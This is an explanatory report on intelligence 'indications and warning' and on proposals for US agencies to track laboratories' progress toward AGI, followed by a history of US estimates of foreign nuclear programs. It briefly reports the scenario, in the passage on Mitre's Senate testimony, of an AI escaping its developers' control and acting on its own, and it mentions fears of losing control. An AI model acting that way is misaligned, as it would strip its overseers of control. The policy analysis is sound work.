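# Intelligence Warning of Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

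## What is indications and warning, and what would it mean for AI?

Indications and warning is the intelligence practice of watching a fixed list of signs to alert leaders to a threatening development before it happens. American intelligence agencies developed it in the late 1940s, when they feared a surprise attack by the Soviet Union or another communist state. Analysts, think tanks and legislators now propose that the same agencies use it to follow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. The agencies would watch advanced AI laboratories and tell the president and other senior officials how close any of them was to AGI.

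Warning is meant to change what leaders do, so an accurate report that they never read fails as warning. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the National Intelligence University, writes that warning guards a nation against surprise, and that intelligence services communicate threats and opportunities explicitly in order to prompt an informed response.

Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, wrote the standard account of the method. She wrote it in the early 1970s as a classified textbook for intelligence analysts, and a shorter public edition, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002. Her 1987 pamphlet *Warning Intelligence* traces the term to the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949. Small groups of analysts began listing what a foreign state might do before it started a war. They called these indicator lists, and evidence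 that a listed activity was occurring was an indication. Grabo thought the word well chosen because an indication is a symptom and falls short of certainty. After North Korea surprised Washington by invading the South in June 1950, the agencies set up a joint Watch Committee, which met every week and lasted until 1975.

### How a warning system works

Analysts first define a feared development, such as an armoured attack across a land border, precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. They then ask what the attacker would have to do beforehand, and those activities become the indicators. For example, the army would move fuel and ammunition forward, cancel leave, call up reservists and empty hospital beds.

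Indicators differ in diagnostic value, which is how much more likely an indicator is to appear if the feared development is happening than if it is not. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a call-up of reservists is four times as likely before an attack as at other times, seeing one raises the odds to 4 to 9, a chance of about 31 per cent. If the army calls up its reservists every spring whether or not it means to fight, the multiplier is one, and seeing a call-up should not change the estimate. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A large exercise will produce both a call-up and fuel convoys, so the convoys add little evidence once analysts know about the call-up.

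None of this works without a baseline, a record of what the adversary normally does at that time of year. With the list and the baseline in hand, the agencies direct their collection at the items on the list. US agencies sort collection into disciplines:

- Human sources are people with access to information who pass it to an intelligence officer.
- Intercepted communications include telephone calls, messages and data that an agency captures in transit.
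- Imagery consists of pictures that satellites and aircraft take of places on the ground.
- Technical signatures are physical traces, such as heat, radiation or vibration, that a particular activity gives off.
- Open sources are publicly or commercially available material, from newspapers and scientific papers to company filings.

Collectors find more when someone tells them what to look for. Grabo argued that the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor if it had fully used its existing reconnaissance forces to search for the Japanese fleet. Commanders did not order the search because they did not take the threat seriously enough, so an error of analysis caused the gap in collection. She thought this was common, and that studies of past failures had blamed poor analysis more often than poor collection.

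The next step is therefore for analysts to judge what the indications mean together. Grabo argues that the best judgements come from going back over weeks or months of material, which an officer on a 24-hour watch desk has no time to do. She wanted some analysts to do nothing else. The CIA's analytic directorate took a different view. Its guidance was that "every analyst is a warning analyst", as quoted in the editor's note to Davis (2003), a paper on strategic warning by a CIA veteran. Both approaches have merit. A warning specialist keeps track of old indications that everybody else has forgotten, while an analyst who covers a country or a technology full-time is better placed to notice something odd about it.

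The last step is to deliver the warning. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, insists that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. He must trust the people warning him enough to act. In practice, agencies usually issue a series of reports and estimates rather than one decisive message. The reports and estimates grow more definite as indications accumulate, although sometimes they never do.

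Grabo recalls a colleague pointing out that analysts who used the indications method had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, since no one had believed them. Grabo took the forecasts as evidence that the method works and the disbelief as the real problem. Her examples support the second point but are weaker evidence for the first, because a list of correct forecasts shows little about a method without a count of the times it pointed to an attack that never came.

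### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote the best-known study of why warning fails, *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She recounts that American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes before the attack of December 1941, yet the country was still unprepared. To explain this, she separates signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of incomplete and conflicting material around them.

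The noise was plausible at the time. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Anyone who reads the files today can pick out the signals easily because they know which target was the right one, which the analysts of 1941 did not.

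Collecting more can therefore make things worse if most of what comes in is noise. Grabo agrees that sheer volume gets in the way of analysis, and adds that even a lot of confirming evidence can make analysts suspicious, because they doubt that an enemy planning a surprise would make it so obvious.

Waiting for a warning sign that nobody could misread may not work, because even experts can disagree about what that sign would be. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes a group of military planners who tried to name an unmistakable indicator of a coming conflict. Whenever one officer proposed an indicator, every other officer at the table disputed it, and after more than ninety minutes the argument was only getting more bitter. These were professionals discussing war, which has a long record of cases to learn from.

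### What kind of warning AI would need

Military and intelligence officers distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Tactical warning, in Grabo's account, is notice that an attack has begun or is so close that the forces are already moving. It is useful to a commander but comes too late for a government to change its plans. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures and, ideally, head off the threat. Proposals to track AGI are mostly meant to provide strategic warning. A president who learned that a rival's laboratory had finished building AGI last week would have far fewer choices than one who had learned two years earlier that the laboratory was on course to build it.

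In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) make this argument for new technologies in general. They write that once a technology has emerged, it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare for its effects, so governments increasingly need strategic warning that it is about to emerge. This goes well beyond the older idea of warning. Grabo used "warning intelligence" mainly for military action by hostile states and for conflicts that might draw them in. By 1987 she had noticed newer problems, such as oil shocks, drug trafficking and terrorism, but thought that experts in those subjects could mostly handle them. Progress in a software laboratory is even further from the cases on which she built the method.

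Classic warning also depends on telling capability (what an adversary is able to do) from intention (what it has decided to do). During the Cold War, agencies found it somewhat easier to count Soviet tanks than to learn what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. With AGI, the intention to build it is often public. China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set out its plans for AGI in 2023. Outsiders don't know whether a given laboratory can build it, or how soon. *Capability Surprise*, a 2008 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, dealt with this kind of uncertainty. It examined surprises that come from a scientific breakthrough, unusually fast fielding or a new way of operating, and it identified a few "known surprises" important enough that the nation ought to be anticipating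 them already. Intention would matter again once a government had AGI, because it would still have to decide what to do with it.

The most important distinction here is between secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows and hides. In early December 1941, the coming attack on Pearl Harbor was a secret, because people in Tokyo knew about it and a spy or codebreaker could in principle have discovered it. A mystery is an outcome that nobody yet knows. A few years earlier, whether Japan would go to war with the United States at all was a mystery, even in Tokyo. Better intelligence collection can uncover a secret, but an analyst can offer at most a reasoned probability about a mystery.

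AGI involves both secrets and mysteries. The number of chips in an undeclared data centre is a secret, and so is an unreleased model's test score. Whether the next, larger model will be able to do the work of a good scientist may be a mystery even to the people training it, so an agency that stole all their documents could still have to guess.

### What the warning would be about

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time, so the systems it refers to change from year to year. "Compute" is the processing power developers use to train and run those models. It comes from specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, which makes it one of the more visible parts of an AI project.

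AGI is harder to define, and a warning system has to start from a definition of what it is meant to detect. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". A system could meet this definition and still fail at some things any adult can do.

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues reject both the term AGI and the use of human intelligence as the standard. They prefer "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that works autonomously in new situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. They argue that comparison with people brings in consciousness, emotion and morality, which have little to do with solving problems. They also think the comparison could lead analysts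 to overlook research in countries such as China that are less attached to the human model.

An agency could reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on which of these two definitions it used. If a system could run a complicated research program by itself, in fields new to it, but failed at most ordinary human work, Hannas and colleagues would have good reason to issue a warning, while an analyst counting human tasks would report that AGI was some way off. A system that handled most office work but broke down whenever conditions changed would reverse these conclusions. Other definitions are stricter. One that Hannas and colleagues cite requires the ability to learn *any* intellectual task that a human can, so a single persistent weakness would be enough to prevent a warning.

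The broader term protects analysts from watching for the wrong thing, but it has no threshold. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there were no metrics for progress toward advanced AI and no clear line at which it begins. Officials had the same trouble two years later. John Beieler was then chief AI officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations. He told The Washington Times (2024) that no one was close to AGI, but that even measuring whether anyone could produce it was difficult. He also said that AI systems seemed to have quietly "blown past" the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. If he was right, AI had passed the field's most famous indicator, a benchmark for more than half a century, without anyone treating it as a warning.

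Better measures of AI progress have appeared since, but they don't define how much progress would amount to AGI. Instead of asking about AGI, an agency might do better to ask about particular abilities, such as whether a system can carry out AI research without human help. Its analysts could then agree afterward on whether a system had reached that point.

### AI as the tool and AI as the subject

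Much of what officials and researchers write about AI and warning concerns the use of AI to predict wars and coups. In a report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan and colleagues found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They said this was mainly because such events are rare, the data on them are patchy, and the decisions of individual leaders are hard to model. AGI appears in their report chiefly as a tool that might one day help analysts give earlier notice of a conflict. Under the proposals to track AGI, analysts would instead warn about AI itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that agencies will need to use AI themselves to give good warning about it.

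### Foreign and domestic laboratories

Warning about AGI would require watching foreign laboratories, above all in China, for which Hannas and colleagues have already built a prototype "watchboard" with its own list of indicators. It would also require watching American companies such as OpenAI, since AGI could just as well appear first in the United States, but the law gives intelligence agencies much less freedom to monitor them.

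## What is the case for having intelligence agencies track progress toward AGI?

People who want intelligence agencies to track AGI disagree about a great deal, but their proposals rest on the same four premises:

1. AGI could shift power between states or cause a catastrophe.
2. Leaders who had notice of it could do something useful with the time.
3. Some of the facts they would need are secret.
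4. Intelligence agencies can obtain facts that nobody else can.

If AGI matters and advance warning of it is useful, a government should follow AI progress closely. Intelligence agencies are needed for this only if some of the important facts are secret and the agencies can find them out. Otherwise, a civilian department could do it from published material.

The case does not assume that AGI will arrive by a particular date, or at all. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), co-written by Jim Mitre, a RAND vice-president and former Pentagon official, does not try to guess whether AGI is a few years away, a few decades away or never coming. It argues that the consequences would be so large that the government should prepare anyway. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more doubtful, saying that no one knows how to define AGI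 or whether it is possible, but it still concludes that officials should take precautions. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, but the reasoning holds only if the precautions are cheap and do no harm themselves, and critics of AGI tracking dispute both.

### Power and catastrophe

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that a leading AI company announces a model equal to a million programmers from the top 1 per cent. A state with such a system might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break into enemy networks so thoroughly that a first cyber strike would be decisive. AGI might also shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it. Non-experts might use it to learn how to make dangerous weapons, or it might escape its developers' control and act on its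 own. The race to build it might also start a war. Mitre told the senators that the government should learn the current state of the technology, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

Much has to happen before a laboratory result changes the balance of power. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and AGI would have to do valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. He writes that this could sometimes prove unworkable. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, sets a stricter condition, under which AGI would cause strategic surprise only if its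 applications were both transparent and integrated into military capabilities. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing.

These objections don't defeat the premise, but they mean analysts would have to watch more than laboratories. Otherwise, an agency could report a Chinese breakthrough without knowing whether China's army or factories could use it.

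They also have little bearing on catastrophe, which could happen even if no government put AGI to good use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) worries about systems that could do catastrophic harm directly and about weaker ones that could help to build them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. If he is right, the danger could come from any laboratory, including an American one, before anyone had built AGI.

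### What leaders could do with notice

Barnett explains that a warning is more useful before a dangerous model is trained than after. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model, and most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which governments could find and supervise. Once the model is trained, a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to copy because they take up about a terabyte in the largest openly available models. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A government that learned of the model only after training would therefore have to watch small clusters everywhere instead of acting at a handful of sites.

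He concludes that governments need to know when to restrain AI, and that they should follow progress in other countries as well as their own. But he concedes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, so he wants governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer evidence. This weakens his case for tracking as a source of warning. Tracking would still have a more modest use in finding out where the chips are and how far rivals have got, which governments would need to know before they could agree to stop.

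Others want warnings to trigger a response agreed in advance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government set thresholds for the automation of AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safer work, or to spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that the plan can't be carried out without preparation now, including more government visibility into automated AI research. They aren't certain that such "pacing" would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would have few downsides, or still be useful, if the danger turns out to be small.

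An accurate warning could also be more dangerous than no warning, if it led leaders to do something terrible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China and the United States, the two leading AI countries, both have nuclear weapons. Either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if it were clear that the rival's AI was going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

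Chinese officials may take American tracking of China's AGI progress as preparation for an attack, because at least one American proposal links such intelligence to the use of force. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive action against China's AGI efforts. The options in his report range from espionage to bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism".

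Still, leaders wouldn't stay calm just because they had no intelligence on a rival's progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the perception that an adversary is months from AGI can itself be destabilising, because rivals will act on rumours. An agency that could disprove a rumour would make war less likely. Warning can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it corrects or confirms a fear and whether a president has options short of force.

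### What is secret

A RAND exercise shows what officials would like to know. In *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior advisers to the president in six runs of the same scenario. The scenario opened with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

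The decision, the budget and the deadline are secrets, and real analysts would be lucky to learn all three. Whether the program could succeed within a year is a mystery.

Outsiders' knowledge of China has this sort of gap. The prevailing expert view is that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AGI. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, cites a 2025 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort. He also noted that the Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general-purpose AI", so a translated policy document may sound more ambitious than it is. But he acknowledged that he had no visibility into China's defence sector. An intelligence agency would most want to rule out a secret military program, which published evidence can't do.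 This is a reason for agencies to investigate, though it isn't evidence that such a program exists.

American laboratories also keep secrets. Barnett warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

One objection is that the facts companies hide may not be the ones that matter. Barnett himself says that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before someone trains it. Stokes allows that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case there might be no single fact for a company to hide. Hidden facts may also be very hard to see from outside. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compares AI with nuclear inspections, where inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace of whether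 the chips were doing permitted or forbidden work.

### What agencies could add

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has the most concrete list of things a spy agency might do. It discusses a proposed device, built into AI chips, that would enforce internationally agreed rules, and it lists ways to catch those who break them. Agencies might watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest they have joined a secret project. Agencies might also penetrate foreign armed forces and intelligence services, look for undeclared data centres, and investigate companies that seem to be fronts. Watching researchers could work because, according to Barnett, relatively few people can push the field forward, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them without someone noticing.

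The same paper cites Operation Outside the Box as a precedent in which intelligence agencies exposed an undeclared nuclear site. Israel bombed the site, a reactor in Syria, in 2007, before international inspectors had seen it. The example supports the claim that agencies can find what others miss, but it also supports the fear that governments might respond to such findings with military force.

Think tanks can study the chip supply chain or count influential Chinese research papers, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government pay them to do more of this. She would have intelligence officers estimate the energy use of Chinese data centres from electricity-grid data, check how well export controls are working against chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important organisations and researchers. Outsiders could attempt much of that too, so the strongest argument for using an agency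 is that it can obtain material that outsiders cannot lawfully or safely get, such as a stolen test result or an intercepted conversation.

The case for using intelligence agencies is weak for American laboratories, because the US government has legal authority over them and can demand answers, which it can't do in China. Barnett's proposals for American laboratories include mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and perhaps resident inspectors, none of which requires spying.

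### Warning for opposed ends

Advocates of better tracking would use it for different and sometimes opposite purposes. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* treats AGI as a competition with China that the United States must lead. Anyone who shares that aim would see news of Chinese progress as a reason for the United States to go faster.

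Stokes also wants the United States to compete, but his position is harder to classify because he wants diplomatic channels with Beijing too and says that leaders will have to manage the tension between rivalry and cooperation. His nine recommendations include "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI" and the performance thresholds that leading systems reach. Counting inputs such as chips would give earlier notice, since an agency can do it before training begins, but testing performance would give firmer evidence once there is a model to test. He also recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might stop China from developing AGI, and preparation to steal the technology if China gets it first.

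While Barnett wants warning so that governments can stop AGI development, Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to keep them from rushing without cause. She fears that if the US government took over AGI development, its project would take reckless risks because it wrongly believed China was close behind. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb had made their own work less cautious. She believes Western observers have also overestimated China's AI progress, and mentions the panic over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. She proposes an intelligence division, perhaps inside the Defense Department, kept strictly apart from the people building AGI because they could use exaggerated reports about China to justify moving faster.

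If an agency reported that a Chinese laboratory was a year from AGI, someone trying to win the race to AGI would ask for more money and fewer restrictions. Barnett would want talks with Beijing about a joint halt, and Hastings-Woodhouse would first want to know if the report was true. Someone trying to win or to stop the race would most fear a late warning, while someone trying to slow down safely would be more worried about a false alarm.

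Leaders' aims also affect which laboratories matter. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguishes the race with China from the race toward AGI or superintelligence itself, which is not a contest between nations. An agency that watched only China would help only with the first. A leader who feared losing control of AI would need to know just as much about laboratories in California as about those in China.

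Some proposals try to avoid choosing between racing to build AGI and restricting progress toward it. Mitre points out that a crash program might spur China to race, while a moratorium might let China get ahead, and says that leaders should at a minimum avoid technological surprise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets the goal of avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than winning the race or restricting progress.

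The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that works on global risks, took a similar line when it convened about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. According to its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants discussed "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking however fast AI developed. They thought ordinary AI benchmarks were poor guides to danger, and the policy options drawn from the meeting name three warning signs instead: a system that can automate much of research and development, one that can work alone for long periods, and one that can contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Participants also suggested watching for increased bioweapons activity as AI improved. Another option was a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to bring together intelligence, planning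 and policy analysis without directing AI development. The Federation offered these options for discussion, and individual participants did not necessarily endorse them.

### The sceptics

Some critics think there is nothing to warn of. Azernews quotes the technology site Futurism, which called AGI a concept that "remains a fantasy" and argued that fear of it could justify preparations for war. Precautions against a small risk can still be worthwhile, but not if they make a war more likely. This objection is therefore stronger against plans to bomb data centres than against assigning a few analysts to study them.

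Others say the term AGI is too vague to use. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, a fair question for a president deciding whether to act on such a report. Tracking particular abilities avoids this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends indicators that decision-makers can observe and act on, such as the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves.

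A harder objection is that AI may develop too gradually for warnings to be useful. The Federation's background paper describes the view that AI is a "normal technology" like steam power or electricity, which changes a country over decades as people learn to use it. No intelligence officer could have usefully warned a president that electricity was about to arrive. If AI is like that, leaders need regular assessments of who is using it well rather than a warning that it is coming. But gradual progress can still have sudden consequences, such as the first system that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and analysts could warn of each of these separately.

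The last complaint is that tracking AGI is the wrong priority. An article in The Center Square (2025) argues that AI companies feed the sense that AGI is imminent, and that the country lacks careful, evidence-based plans for using AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts military adoption ahead of technical leadership, and notes that the AI company Anthropic already had its models on classified government networks. Some of the Federation's participants likewise thought that China might gain more from cheap, adequate AI used everywhere than from the best model. If they are right, an analyst would do more good finding out which Chinese army units use AI today, and for what, than estimating how far China is from AGI. Both jobs require knowledge of China's chips, data centres and engineers, but a collector may have to choose between a source in a research laboratory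 and one in an army headquarters.

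## How well did US intelligence track foreign nuclear programs?

Since the Second World War, American intelligence agencies have estimated how close other countries were to a nuclear bomb. Historians can now compare many of the declassified estimates with what those countries were doing, and so test the claim that intelligence agencies can find out what nobody else can.

Analysts had to judge whether a government meant to build a bomb, how soon it could have one, and when it would test one. An agency could get one of these right and another wrong. In 1998, for example, American analysts knew that India could test a bomb whenever it chose, but they didn't know it was about to.

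### Germany

American scientists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, in 1938. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, had stayed in Germany, and the Americans had little evidence of what he had achieved, so they assumed that German work on a bomb was well advanced.

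General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build an American bomb, wanted better evidence of Germany's progress. In late 1943 he helped set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany, seizing documents and uranium and detaining physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, correctly concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Heisenberg's group never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

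Alsos corrected an overestimate only eight months before the Americans tested their own bomb. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson describes the historian Vince Houghton's view that the effort against Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, while the later effort against the Soviet Union failed because several agencies shared the work. That may be part of the reason, but Alsos also followed an advancing army, so its members could enter German laboratories and question the people who worked there. They could not have done that in the Soviet Union, however well Washington organised itself.

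### The Soviet Union

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates made its first forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1946. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the official forecast over the next three years:

| Date of estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
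| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The July 1949 forecast comes from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the committee's most probable date and about ten months before the earliest date it thought possible. Steury points out that three years of analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. Others did no better. British intelligence expected a bomb by January 1951. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build one.

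The analysts could see very little of the Soviet program. Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy, and the interior ministry ran the program's sites, which were deep inside the country. So the analysts focused on uranium, which the Soviets could not do without. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British were taking control of supplies elsewhere. The analysts concluded that a uranium shortage would hold the program back. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, and they used poor ore, some of it only 1 or 2 per cent uranium.

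Evidence at the time suggested that the shortage wasn't real. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had started making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the works was sending 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much calcium that pure. Each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

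In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to indicate two plutonium reactors, but they set this aside because the uranium reserves they had estimated could not support a project of that size. They should have doubted the reserves estimate instead, because it was the weaker evidence. It rested on surveys from a time when few people had much reason to look for uranium. The calcium figure came from a man inside the works, and wartime aerial photographs supported it.

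By July 1949, US analysts also had signs that the Soviets had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant, which was why they allowed for a bomb as early as mid-1950. But they thought the Soviets might have built the plant before having any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

Collectors had done their job at Bitterfeld, so the failure was one of analysis. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris, and the CIA's head of scientific intelligence blamed the geological reasoning in particular. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, were not used to relying on reports from spies. They may also have had too little time for the subject, since none of the office's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was specifically about atomic energy.

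### How the Air Force found the test

On 3 September 1949 a US Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test. A nuclear explosion vaporises the bomb and everything near it, and the vapour cools into fine dust that the wind carries for thousands of miles. In air sampling, the method used on that flight, a plane passes air through filter papers, technicians check the papers for radioactivity, and chemists separate the elements on any paper with an unusually high reading.

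The chemists can work out when the explosion happened, because fission produces a known mixture of elements that decay at different speeds. Molybdenum-99, for instance, loses half its radioactive atoms every 2.75 days, and barium-140 every 12.75 days. After *t* days, the ratio of molybdenum to barium has fallen to this fraction of its starting value:

2^(−*t*/2.75 + *t*/12.75)

That is about 37 per cent after five days and 14 per cent after ten, so the ratio on the paper gives a date. If several pairs of elements give the same date, they formed in an instant, as in a bomb, rather than over months in a reactor. Weather records then show roughly where the dust came from.

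Air sampling can detect a nuclear test but can't warn of one, because it relies on dust from the explosion. It was still valuable in 1949, when it revealed a Soviet test. According to the history *JOE-1* (2009), Soviet leaders probably did not know that the United States could detect an explosion. They had wanted to keep the test quiet so that the Americans would not speed up their own weapons work. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

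The forecasters were slower to change their minds. Steury dates the last appearance of the mid-1953 forecast to 24 August, five days before the test. In *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Burr finds it in a CIA paper released three days before Truman's announcement, more than two weeks after the plane collected the dust. If Burr is right, the CIA was still forecasting the bomb after another part of the government had detected it.

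### China

By the 1960s the United States could photograph Chinese nuclear sites from above. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) reported that new photographs had shown a more ambitious program than analysts had expected. A year later, analysts had to judge from conflicting evidence whether China was about to test a bomb. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (26 August 1964), a special estimate that several agencies helped prepare, set out that evidence.

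Photographs from early August showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, in the far west of China, with bunkers and positions for instruments around it. The analysts were now convinced it was a nuclear test site, and thought it could be ready in about two months. But they did not think China had the material for a bomb. The only plutonium-producing reactor they had identified, at Baotou, had probably started up in early 1964, and no earlier than late 1963. China would need at least 18 months from the reactor's startup to get a bomb ready, so they did not expect one before mid-1965.

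The analysts admitted that it would be odd to prepare a test site with no bomb to test. They considered whether China had another, undiscovered reactor, and noted that they had photographed only about half the places where one might be. They decided that some parts of the Chinese program were probably just running ahead of others. They judged that the test would come after the end of 1964, but said they could not be very confident.

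China tested its bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium, so the Baotou calculation had been about the wrong material. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts knew about but had dismissed as unfinished.

Analysts corrected the forecast one day before the test. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964), a CIA memorandum dated 15 October, withdrew the August judgement. The site was now essentially finished, and flights to the area had resumed in late September. A second look at Baotou had shown that it had enough electric power to run the reactor by March 1963, so the reactor might have started earlier than the analysts had assumed. The memorandum put the test within six to eight months and warned that it could come at any time.

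Realtime1960s' *Rusk Predicts Nuclear Explosion by Communist China* (1964) reports that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had already told the public on 29 September that China might test a bomb "in the near future". He also promised that the United States would know if it did, although nobody could tell him the date in advance.

US intelligence did much better this time than in 1949. Its best guess in August was wrong by a few months, but a reader who took its stated doubts seriously would have been ready for a test in October.

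### India

India's nuclear tests surprised the United States twice. Before the first, in May 1974, the Nixon administration gave the Indian program a low priority, and intelligence reporting on it declined in the last 20 months, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. The State Department's intelligence bureau had predicted in 1972 that India could prepare an underground test without American agencies noticing.

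In late 1995, US intelligence noticed that India was preparing for a nuclear test. Satellites photographed the preparations at Pokhran, India's desert test site, though Burr (2013) finds that the pictures were "as clear as mud". American diplomats protested, and India called off the test. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, notes that the protest may also have taught the Indians what the satellites could see.

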